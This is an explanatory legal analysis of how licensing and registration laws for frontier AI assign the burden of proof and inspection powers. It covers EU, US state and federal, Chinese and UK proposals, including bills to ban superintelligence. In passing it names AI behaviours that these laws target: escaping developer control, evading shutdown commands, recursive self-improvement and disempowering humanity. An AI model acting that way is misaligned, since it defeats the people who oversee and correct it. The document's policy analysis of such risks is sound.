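# Burden of proof and inspection powers under licensing of frontier AI development

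## What a licence requires and what a burden of proof decides

A licence for frontier AI development is a legal permission that a company would need before it trains, and perhaps before it releases, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, able to write software, answer questions in medicine or law and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Proposals to license this work borrow from aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where the state has long required permission first. A licensing law must settle who has to prove what when a company and the licensing authority disagree. This burden of proof decides the cases in which the evidence gives no clear answer, and there are likely to be many such cases with frontier models.

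### How a frontier model is made, and where a licence could attach

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, divides frontier AI development into three stages. First, the developer needs a computing cluster, a site with thousands of specialised chips, which it may own but often rents from a cloud company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. It then trains the model, which starts as a set of random numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights using huge quantities of data until the model can do useful work. Finally, the developer deploys the model, either by offering it through a website or programming interface or by publishing the weights so that anyone can download and alter them.

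A licence could apply at any of these stages. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centres where frontier training may take place, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. A legislature could instead require a single licence before any work begins, with conditions that last through deployment. Or it could license only deployment, and refuse a licence to any model trained without adequate security. Smith doubts that licensing deployment alone is enough, since a rival state could steal a model from a poorly secured cluster before the developer releases it.

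Six months earlier, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had made the case for extending licensing back into development. Their July white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, had contributors from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It contrasted penalties after the fact with a licence beforehand, and likened a deployment licence to the testing a medicine must pass before sale. They acknowledged that approval during development is rarer, but found two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, go through security checks and accept inspections. They worried about theft, and about developers using a model internally and trying it out on small groups well before launch. They thought licensing suited only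 the highest-risk work, where other rules looked inadequate, and warned that it could overburden developers of the models of 2023.

Two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, took up the idea that September. Under the framework from Blumenthal's office, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body. Licences would depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). However, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the framework as proposed and not enacted. The framework does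 not specify what should happen if an audit neither confirms nor refutes an applicant's claims.

### When the evidence is evenly balanced

Suppose a law bars the release of any model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. A developer wants to release a new model, and two equally skilled and honest teams of specialists test it. One team gets usable instructions out of the model, while the other gets nothing that a textbook would not provide. The tribunal has no reason to prefer either result. On the same evidence, the developer may release the model if the authority must prove danger, but not if the developer must prove safety.

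The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence leaves the matter undecided. The burden of production is the smaller duty to put forward enough evidence for the tribunal to consider a point at all. If the developer in the example wants to argue that a filter would block the dangerous answers, it has to bring test results or a witness, because its lawyer's word is not enough. It may still lose on the point after presenting that evidence.

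The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be. Civil courts usually ask whether a fact is more likely than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Simple arithmetic shows how the standard and the burden interact, although judges do not work in numbers. Let *p* be the tribunal's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous, and let *s* be the probability that the party with the burden must exceed. An authority with the burden can stop the model only if *p* is greater than *s*. A developer with the burden can release it only if 1 − *p* is greater than *s*, so *p* must be below 1 − *s*. The two rules give opposite results whenever *p* is between 1 − *s* and *s*. At a standard of 0.5, that happens only in an exact tie. At 0.9, it happens whenever *p* is between 0.1 and 0.9, so the burden alone decides nearly every case likely to be contested.

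Frontier models will often fall inside that range. Anderljung and colleagues put models in a separate category when assessors have found no severe risk but remain notably uncertain, for instance because later techniques might bring out more dangerous abilities.

A legislature can also ease a burden with a rebuttable presumption, a rule that treats one fact as proved once another has been shown, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The law in the example might presume danger wherever a developer had failed to keep its test records. US export law gained such a presumption in November 2026, in a rule on advanced chips for data centres. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule presumes that a supplier knows of a prohibited end use if the data centre will not hand over information about its customers. Knowledge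 is hard to prove directly, so the presumption lets the government rely on the refusal, which is easy to prove.

### Three separate things to prove

A dispute about a training run can be about whether the law covers the activity, whether the developer holds an authorisation for it, or whether the work is safe or complies with the rules. The burden of proof may fall on different parties for different questions.

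What a licensing regime covers depends on a definition, and early proposals defined their scope poorly. The Hawley-Blumenthal framework gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as an example but supplied no test. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, observed that licensing AI firms properly would first require a definition of the key elements. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their own definition, which depended on whether a model *could* have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, was too imprecise for a regulator to use. They suggested a very large amount of training computation as a first marker. Such a compute threshold counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Its practical advantage is that an authority can apply it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

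A developer either has a licence or has none, but establishing authorisation also depends on what the licence is for. Anderljung and colleagues note that a state could license either the entity or the activity. If it licenses the activity, someone has to show that the run in the data centre is the one the licence describes. Under Smith's scheme, which licenses hardware, training and deployment separately, an unlicensed developer could also be working in a properly licensed data centre.

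Most proposals combine safety and compliance, but the two require different evidence. A developer can prove compliance with records showing that it ran the prescribed tests and protected the weights. To prove safety, it has to predict how a model will behave in the hands of many users, some of them hostile. Before training there is no model to test, so an applicant for a development licence could offer little direct evidence about the model's behaviour. The conditions that Anderljung and colleagues proposed for that stage reflect this: security against theft, registers of incidents, and a risk assessment before each new run. They add that training can take several months and that developers commonly save copies of the model partway through, which gives an authority something to examine before the run ends. For deployment, Smith would require the developer to demonstrate that the model behaves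 safely.

A single statute could therefore require a prosecutor to prove that a training run crossed the compute threshold and require the defendant to produce its licence. It could also require every applicant to prove compliance to get a licence, and require the authority to prove a breach to revoke it.

### From registration to an outright ban

The easiest way to tell the possible regimes apart is to ask what happens when the authority does nothing.

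| Regime | What the developer must do first | If the authority does nothing | Who must persuade on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | File a notice | Work continues | The authority, in order to stop the work |
| Notify-and-wait | File a notice and wait a fixed period | Work begins when the period ends | The authority, ordinarily before the period ends |
| Licensing | Obtain permission | Work remains unlawful | The developer, in order to begin |
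| Outright ban | Nothing it does is enough | Work remains unlawful | Nobody, because safety is no defence |

Notify-and-wait is a form of registration regime, since the developer may proceed unless the authority acts and justifies doing so. Licensing and an outright ban are both prohibition regimes. A ban makes all covered development an offence, while licensing exempts developers who hold a licence.

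Recent proposals fall at several points on this range. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave members of Congress a draft bill in 2026 that would put a heavy burden on the state. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), reports that only the Department of Commerce could block a model, and only by asking a federal judge to halt it. The department would need to point to a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

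Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved some way towards notify-and-wait on 30 November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he suggested a possible delay of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build a more advanced successor, along with independent testing and a government power to block unsafe models. The delay by itself would not shift the burden of proof, because it would give an authority time to investigate but would not require the developer to persuade anyone before going ahead.

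Lawmakers can also mix regimes. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) explains that exporters need only register while the list is in draft. Afterwards, 26 of the technologies would need an export licence and the other 14 could not be exported. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligence, AI that would surpass people at most intellectual tasks. The American bill would also require government authorisation for less advanced models, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide).

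### Who holds the evidence

Under all of these regimes, the developer starts with most of the evidence. It has the weights, the training data, the training logs, its own test results and records of how its staff use the model. The owner of a rented cluster can tell how many chips ran and for how long, but not necessarily what they were computing. An authority starts with little more than its own register of licences. The British government is better informed than most because its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the companies' cooperation. Yet the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents.

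Industry also has much of the expertise. Smith found it in companies and universities but lacking in the US federal government. Anderljung and colleagues feared that such a gap would make it easier for the industry to capture its regulator, so that the agency served the firms it oversees.

This imbalance is a common argument for putting the burden on the developer, which can produce the evidence more easily than anyone else. The argument is good for facts the developer knows, such as the size of a training run. It is weaker for safety, because a developer may hold all the evidence and still not know whether its model is safe. Smith points out that even leading developers have discovered safety problems and new capabilities after training and deploying a model. Even an honest company may be unable to prove that a danger is absent, so a strict rule would hold back some safe models along with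 the dangerous ones.

An authority needs investigative powers whether it or the developer bears the burden of proof. If the authority has to prove a breach, it must be able to obtain evidence, so Anderljung and colleagues list powers to request information, investigate sites and require audits. If the developer has to prove its case, it will choose which tests to show, and the authority needs enough access to find out what is missing. That may be why the Hawley-Blumenthal framework allowed audits of companies that were still applying for a licence. The authority also needs investigative powers to find developers that never apply, because they bear no burden until someone discovers the training run.

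### The law in December 2026

As of December 2026, no country appears to require a statutory licence to develop frontier AI models. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to a model before wider release, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. Tam's summary of the American rules, *United States*, reports that congressional bills to compel audits or testing had not become law by late November, and the state laws it describes centre on safety frameworks, incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection. The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers but does not require them to obtain a licence. The Commons committee found that Britain has no legislative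 framework for frontier AI safety. The British government has rejected the proposed ban on superintelligence as the wrong approach, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Some exports do require licences. The American rule of November 2026 requires them for certain advanced chips, but it also removed an earlier control on the export of model weights, as Holland & Knight point out in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). China's draft list also concerns exports. These jurisdictions matter most because firms based in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models, but a smaller state could have a licensing rule that has attracted little notice.

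Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework that followed the June order a de facto licensing system, though the administration had not published it by mid-October. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveyed existing federal powers and concluded that they could not support a complete scheme for licensing hardware, training and release, so such a scheme would need Congress to legislate. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the executive can meanwhile impose significant sanctions on an AI company without a specific statute, predetermined rules or any need to publish its reasoning. A developer facing such sanctions cannot tell in advance what it would have to show, or what the government would have to prove against it.

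## Registration regimes, where development is lawful until the authority objects

Three laws let a frontier developer make the required disclosures and keep working unless the authority makes a case for stopping it, and one bill would do the same. The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of their most capable models. California has no register, but its SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish safety documents. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires similar documents and adds a register of companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)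 would set up a national version. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July and shows no further step as of early September.

### What triggers a filing and what goes into it

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission when a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The company must give notice within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so they may learn this before training ends. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The model then counts as one with systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the EU market or the public at scale. Its developer takes on extra duties to test it, reduce the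 risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

New York registers companies instead. A developer must register if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Its disclosure statement must give its names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. The statute does not require the statement to cover the model, the computing behind it or any test results. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported in September that registration would begin in November and that a new state office called DIGIT would run it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the office has since opened a portal, which OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers must use by 1 January.

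The FRONTIER Act has a nearly identical disclosure statement, which developers would renew every year with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It defines a large developer differently, as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $1 billion in such spending would therefore have to register under the federal bill but not in New York. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the spending test as a way to reach only the handful of companies building the most powerful models.

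All three American texts also require two public documents. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident involving the model. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. California may therefore first learn of a model on the day of its release. It could learn earlier if a large developer was already using the model internally, because large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

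### When the developer may proceed

New York bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of their share of the office's costs. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause. Both are registration rules rather than licensing rules because neither gives the office a ground for refusing a complete and truthful statement. A developer that files one and pays has met the requirement, whatever officials think of its model.

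If a company fails to file, the authority need only show that the company meets the definition and is not on the register. New York's office may then impose a daily penalty after notice and a hearing. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

Under all of these texts, development may continue while the authority is silent, but under Article 52 that silence can leave a developer with unwanted duties. When a company notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The company must substantiate this argument, and the Commission must reject it otherwise. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. Since the Act classifies any model that meets the condition as posing systemic risk, the extra duties appear to remain in place while the argument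 is unanswered.

The burden of proof moves to the Commission if a company does not notify it. The Commission can designate the model on its own initiative, but must justify the decision using criteria in an annex to the Act, such as the model's size, its training data and its number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

### What the authority must prove before it can intervene

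Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, by bringing a civil action. The grounds are a missing or deficient document, a false or misleading statement, an unreported incident, and a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The law sets no special standard of proof, so the Attorney General presumably must prove a violation to the usual civil standard.

The same law does shift the burden of proof to the developer in retaliation cases. An employee must first show, on the ordinary civil standard, that reporting a danger contributed to the developer's action against them. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. California did not write a similar rule for safety, which would have required a developer to show that its safeguards were adequate once there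 was evidence of danger.

New York also leaves enforcement of the main duties to its Attorney General, who announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Neither state's act makes it a violation to build or release a dangerous model. A developer that describes the danger honestly, publishes on time and follows its framework complies with the law, even if an official is convinced that the model should not be released. Neither act creates a specific power to halt a dangerous model, though Infobae reports that New York is considering emergency shutdown mechanisms for models that escape control.

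The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as one that is present or impending. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to demonstrate that "adequate evidence supports the order". The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes this as the burden of justifying the order.

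The Secretary's burden of proof may be lighter than it looks, because it requires showing only a foreseeable and material risk, not that harm is likely. The bill sets no standard for how strong adequate evidence must be, so a hearing officer who put the chance of a dangerous capability at 30% would have no clear rule for deciding whether that was enough. A provisional order could also take effect on a preliminary determination, before the hearing, so the developer would already have stopped work by the time the Secretary had to justify the order.

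The EU AI Act divides the burden of proof between the Commission and the developer. The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Developers can show compliance by following an approved code of practice, and are presumed to comply if they meet a harmonised European standard that covers the duty. A developer that does neither must demonstrate another adequate way of complying. It needs no permission to release a model, but may have to prove afterwards that it met its duties.

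### What a published framework proves

Publishing a framework proves that it exists and lets anyone check whether it covers the required topics. Publication is weak evidence that the company follows the framework, and even weaker evidence that following it would prevent a disaster. Its main legal effect is to set a standard to which the developer can be held. Under all three American texts, a large developer must comply with its own framework, and the government can sue it if it does not.

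Developers who are held to their own safety commitments have a reason to write them vaguely, because specific commitments expose them to more liability. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that helps untrained people complete a dangerous laboratory task in more than 10% of trials, while another promises to consider appropriate safeguards. If both release a model that reaches 20%, the first company's own test records prove a breach, while the second can say that it considered safeguards and found them sufficient.

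New York's wording offers some protection against this because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California's requires only a description of how the developer approaches it. The difference is small, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two laws as largely converging. Both laws let a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither requires an official to accept the justification, so a company can openly weaken a commitment it finds inconvenient, although it remains answerable for breaches of the earlier version.

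Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Neither act specifies who must prove good faith. The FRONTIER Act's rule on transparency reports is narrower, because the government would have to prove that the developer knew a statement was inaccurate.

The texts differ most in who checks the framework after publication.

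| Law or bill | Who checks that the developer follows its framework | Who judges whether the framework is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The Attorney General, by suing | Nobody with power to reject it |
| RAISE Act | The Attorney General, by suing | State reviewers, with no express power to reject it |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | An independent auditor, every year | The department, through general minimum requirements |
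| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The same kind of auditor | A verification organisation licensed by the government |

New York's reviewers will come from DIGIT and from a new research centre at Binghamton University, which The Paypers says will also evaluate advanced systems independently. The RAISE Act does not require developers to give the centre a model, so how deeply it can evaluate their systems may depend on whether they cooperate.

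The House of Representatives bill is meant to give the authority evidence that the developer has not selected. Auditors would have access to staff, records and systems. They could not have a financial interest in the developer, which would pay them regardless of what they found. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether safeguards were strong enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

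Even so, an unfavourable report would not by itself stop a model. The bill penalises developers that deny the verifier access or fail to respond to its recommendations, but lists no penalty for inadequate safeguards. Regulations might fill that gap by making corrective action compulsory. Otherwise, the most the verifier could do is refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, who would still have to justify an order. If passed, the bill would also override much state law on frameworks, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the bill targets.

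### A proposal to register models before release

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), published a year before California acted, proposed that governments register individual models. Before deployment, a developer would report the model's size, its general architecture, the hardware and computation used, and the amount, type and origin of the training data. The developer would also describe the model's functions, the measures protecting it and the monitoring of its use after release, and give the results of any evaluations it had run. Twice a year, the developer would confirm or correct the entry. This register would give a regulator far more information than New York's list of owners and contacts.

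The register would mostly collect information that developers already had, without requiring new tests or setting a standard that models had to meet. McKernon and colleagues rejected licensing for now because safety evaluations and security standards were too immature to enforce with confidence. They thought a register could help governments prepare for licensing later by showing them which models existed and building officials' expertise.

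The main enforcement measure in the proposal is "injunctive action", which would allow other businesses to use only registered models. Fines set as a percentage of annual turnover would be secondary. Developers have reasons to stay off a register, including the time it takes and the risk of attracting further regulation, so there has to be some disadvantage to staying off. Under this rule, they would lose business customers. The rule also makes proof simple, because a business can check the register before buying a model, a court can check it afterwards, and nobody has to show that an unregistered model is dangerous.

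This works less well for a model the developer keeps for its own use, because no customers can refuse it and the duty to register begins only with deployment. Customers also cannot tell whether the computation or test results in an entry are accurate. McKernon and colleagues concede that, without consequences for non-compliance, a register may not be accurate or useful. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which they describe as an early step, did cover training that was planned or under way, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

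### China's filing system and the line between registration and licensing

China calls its system a filing system. As McKernon and colleagues describe them, the original rules required providers of algorithms that generate content or can influence public opinion to file basic information and a self-assessment within ten days of publication, so a provider could launch first and file afterwards.

With generative AI, the Chinese authorities began in practice to treat a completed filing as a condition of launch. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment as well as a filing for public services capable of influencing opinion. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, had offered its Ernie Bot to a limited group of users since March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August,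 once regulators had cleared it.

The evidence that providers submit also resembles a licence application. A technical standard issued in February 2024 required them to test the model on at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. They also had to show that the model refused at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse. The system is licensing, whatever its Chinese name, because the provider must satisfy officials with these results and the service stays closed to the public if the officials do nothing.

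China's system licenses public services, not development. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company can train a frontier model and use it for its own research without completing the filing. The tests concentrate on what a service tells its users, with much attention to political content, so clearance is poor evidence of whether a model could escape control.

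New York's law could move in the same direction without an amendment. The legislature let DIGIT prescribe the form of the disclosure statement and require further information in it. If the office demanded test results and treated filings with weak results as incomplete, it could keep a developer off the register and make the developer's work in the state unlawful. A developer would have a good argument that the legislature never authorised such a veto, and there is no sign that DIGIT plans one.

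### The case for registration and the main objection

McKernon and colleagues point out that registration takes fewer resources than licensing for both sides, because the developer does not have to assemble a full application before every project and the authority does not have to judge one. Some of the saving is only postponed, because an authority that must prove violations needs investigators and specialists when a dispute arises. A stronger version of registration, such as the FRONTIER Act's, also costs more because it adds registration fees, annual audits and, for the largest companies, continuous verification.

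Registration also gives the government a contact for each registered developer. McKernon and colleagues compare this with company registration, which identifies an agent who can receive legal papers so that a lawsuit can begin. The benefit is modest for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose addresses are already public. It would be greater for a little-known laboratory with a very large training run, but such a laboratory is also the most likely to avoid registering.

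The strongest argument for registration is that officials have to take a position and defend it to stop a model. A licensing office that is understaffed or under political pressure can block one by never answering, which leaves the applicant with no reasoned decision to challenge. The drawback of registration is that delay favours the developer. If testing takes two months and a company publishes the weights in the first week, a finding of danger comes too late to recover the copies.

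Critics object that the authority must build its case from what the developer chose to file. Under California's SB 53, the state receives summaries of the developer's risk assessments, and the developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security. The developer must keep the redacted information for five years, but the law gives officials no routine right to see it. The Attorney General could seek the full test results in a lawsuit, but may need those results to judge whether a lawsuit is worthwhile.

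Supporters of registration can answer that officials need not depend on filings. Employees protected by SB 53 can disclose what a summary left out, and in both states members of the public can report incidents. The FRONTIER Act's auditors and verifiers would examine original records, and Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act let the Commission demand documents and evaluate a model itself. With powers like these, an authority can often prove that a developer hid a bad result or broke a promise. They help less when the developer never ran the relevant test, because there is no result for an employee or auditor to find. Unless someone else tests the model in time, the authority cannot meet its burden and the release goes ahead.

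## Prohibition regimes, where development is unlawful without permission

Under a prohibition regime, development stays unlawful if nobody has tested the model in time. Unlike an outright ban, which nothing lifts, a licensing law allows development with a licence.

A prosecutor has to prove different things under a licensing law and under an outright ban. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law requires a licence above 10^25. The prosecutor needs evidence of the size of the run, and the company's best defence is its licence. Neither side has to prove what the model can do. Now suppose the law offers no licences and forbids any attempt to build superintelligence. The size of the run is weak evidence, because the company may say it was training a better coding assistant. The court has to work out what the company was building from its research plans, internal messages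 and test results, and from experts who may disagree about all of them.

A legislature can avoid that inquiry by choosing a simpler definition. A breach of a ban on every training run above 10^25 FLOP would be at least as easy to prove as a licensing offence, because there would be no licence to dispute. Such a ban would also stop many harmless models from being developed.

### ControlAI's three licences

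ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, which it considers an extinction risk. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, written after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, proposes that governments turn their AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three types of licence.

| Licence | Who needs it | What the applicant must present |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A developer planning a run above 10^25 FLOP | Detailed plans for reducing risk that match the Seoul commitments, including procedures for shutting down a system that poses unacceptable risk |
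| Compute | A cloud provider or data centre operating above 10^17 FLOP per second | Hardware tracking and know-your-customer checks, which identify customers and record what they use |
| Application | A developer building on a licensed model | Compliance of its changes with the safety rules, with automatic approval if they bring no significant gain in capability |

The training threshold measures total computation, while the compute threshold measures speed. A data centre running at 10^17 FLOP per second would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10^25 FLOP. Finishing in 100 days would require almost twelve times that speed. The compute licence therefore covers many sites too small to complete a frontier run alone. This would give the regulator customer records from sites across which a developer might split a large run, but the regulator would also have to license operators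 that will never host one.

A regulator deciding whether to grant a training licence has no model to test yet, so it can judge the applicant only by its plans. It can check that the plans include a way to shut the system down, and can refuse vague plans.

Automatic approval for applications depends on a change bringing no significant gain in capability, but ControlAI does not specify who decides this. If the regulator accepts the developer's own assessment, the application licence works much like registration. If the regulator must agree with that assessment, the developer carries the burden of persuasion.

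The proposal also contains prohibitions that no licence lifts and that apply even below the thresholds. Developers could not build AI that surpasses people in general tasks, AI that can escape its designated environment, or AI that improves other AI. They also could not develop or deploy a system without a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. This last rule resembles licensing because even a developer whose model was too small to need a training licence would have to produce an argument that the model would not use its dangerous capabilities, and would risk breaking the law if the regulator found the argument weak.

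### An American pause that would give way to review

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines both kinds of prohibition. It would pause advanced development, later replace the pause with a federal approval requirement, and ban superintelligence permanently. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

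According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. The EU AI Act uses the same figure, but crossing it there only triggers a notice and extra duties. Including integer operations closes a possible loophole, because a developer could otherwise argue that training calculations done in whole numbers did not count.

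For a new training run, the prosecutor would need to prove little more than its size and date. Violations involving fine-tuning, which means adjusting a trained model with relatively little further training, would be harder to prove. A small company that fine-tuned a large published model would presumably fall under the pause because of the original run, but the records of that run belong to somebody else. The Standard reports that individuals could go to prison for recklessly breaching certain provisions, so a prosecutor might have to show that the company's staff ignored a risk that the model was over the threshold.

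The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A developer's test results would be no defence during the pause, but could decide its application for approval afterwards. No developer could end the pause early with its own evidence. If Congress withheld funding or the president left posts empty, the pause would continue, however safe a particular model might be.

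The permanent ban requires a judgement about the system itself, and its sponsors changed the definition of the AI it covers before introducing the bill. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that would "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. It is harder to prove that a system meets the later definition. A model that equalled a competent lawyer, programmer and translator might have met the first definition, but would meet the second only if it was better than people in most domains. Neither document specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or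 a leading expert.

Both versions have an alternative test, which covers AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. A prosecutor relying on this test would have to prove that the system could do something no AI has done, but would not need to compare it with people across many domains.

The bill would also ban less advanced systems that show warning signs of superintelligence, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report. These signs include evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and recursive self-improvement. Testers can look for each of these signs in existing models. HK01 adds that the bill would forbid owning or funding superintelligence, so a case against an investor could depend on the abilities of a system the investor had never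 used.

Both bills were still in committee after the elections of 3 November, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original backers, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bills, however, because pending bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January. President Trump could veto a new version, and the Democratic majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override him. Lau and colleagues thought it unclear what form the party's AI legislation would take.

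### How the British bill defines superintelligence

ControlAI also drafted Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that day that the government was exploring narrower measures on national security instead. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, as Stan reported. Parliament listed its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November, but there appears to be no published account of a debate or vote that day. It is a private member's bill, meaning one put forward by an individual MP rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law, according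 to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

The bill does not provide for licences. Part 2, which bans superintelligence, binds the Crown, so the government could not exempt its own laboratories either.

Clause 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* (May 2026 draft) defines superintelligence as a system that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The test does not compare the system with human intelligence, so a brilliant mathematical system would not qualify if it had no means of resisting the authorities. A narrower system might qualify if it could disable police and military networks.

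Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition in the bill as introduced, which has "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities". The change probably has no legal effect, because under the Interpretation Act 1978 the singular normally includes the plural. Other clauses may have changed more between May and September.

Clause 9 makes it an offence to intentionally deploy or operate a superintelligence. The prosecutor would have to prove that the system met the definition in clause 3, ideally before it used its capabilities against the police. The draft's other main offences avoid this difficulty of proof because they apply to work that might lead to superintelligence.

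### Intent, recklessness and the two presumptions

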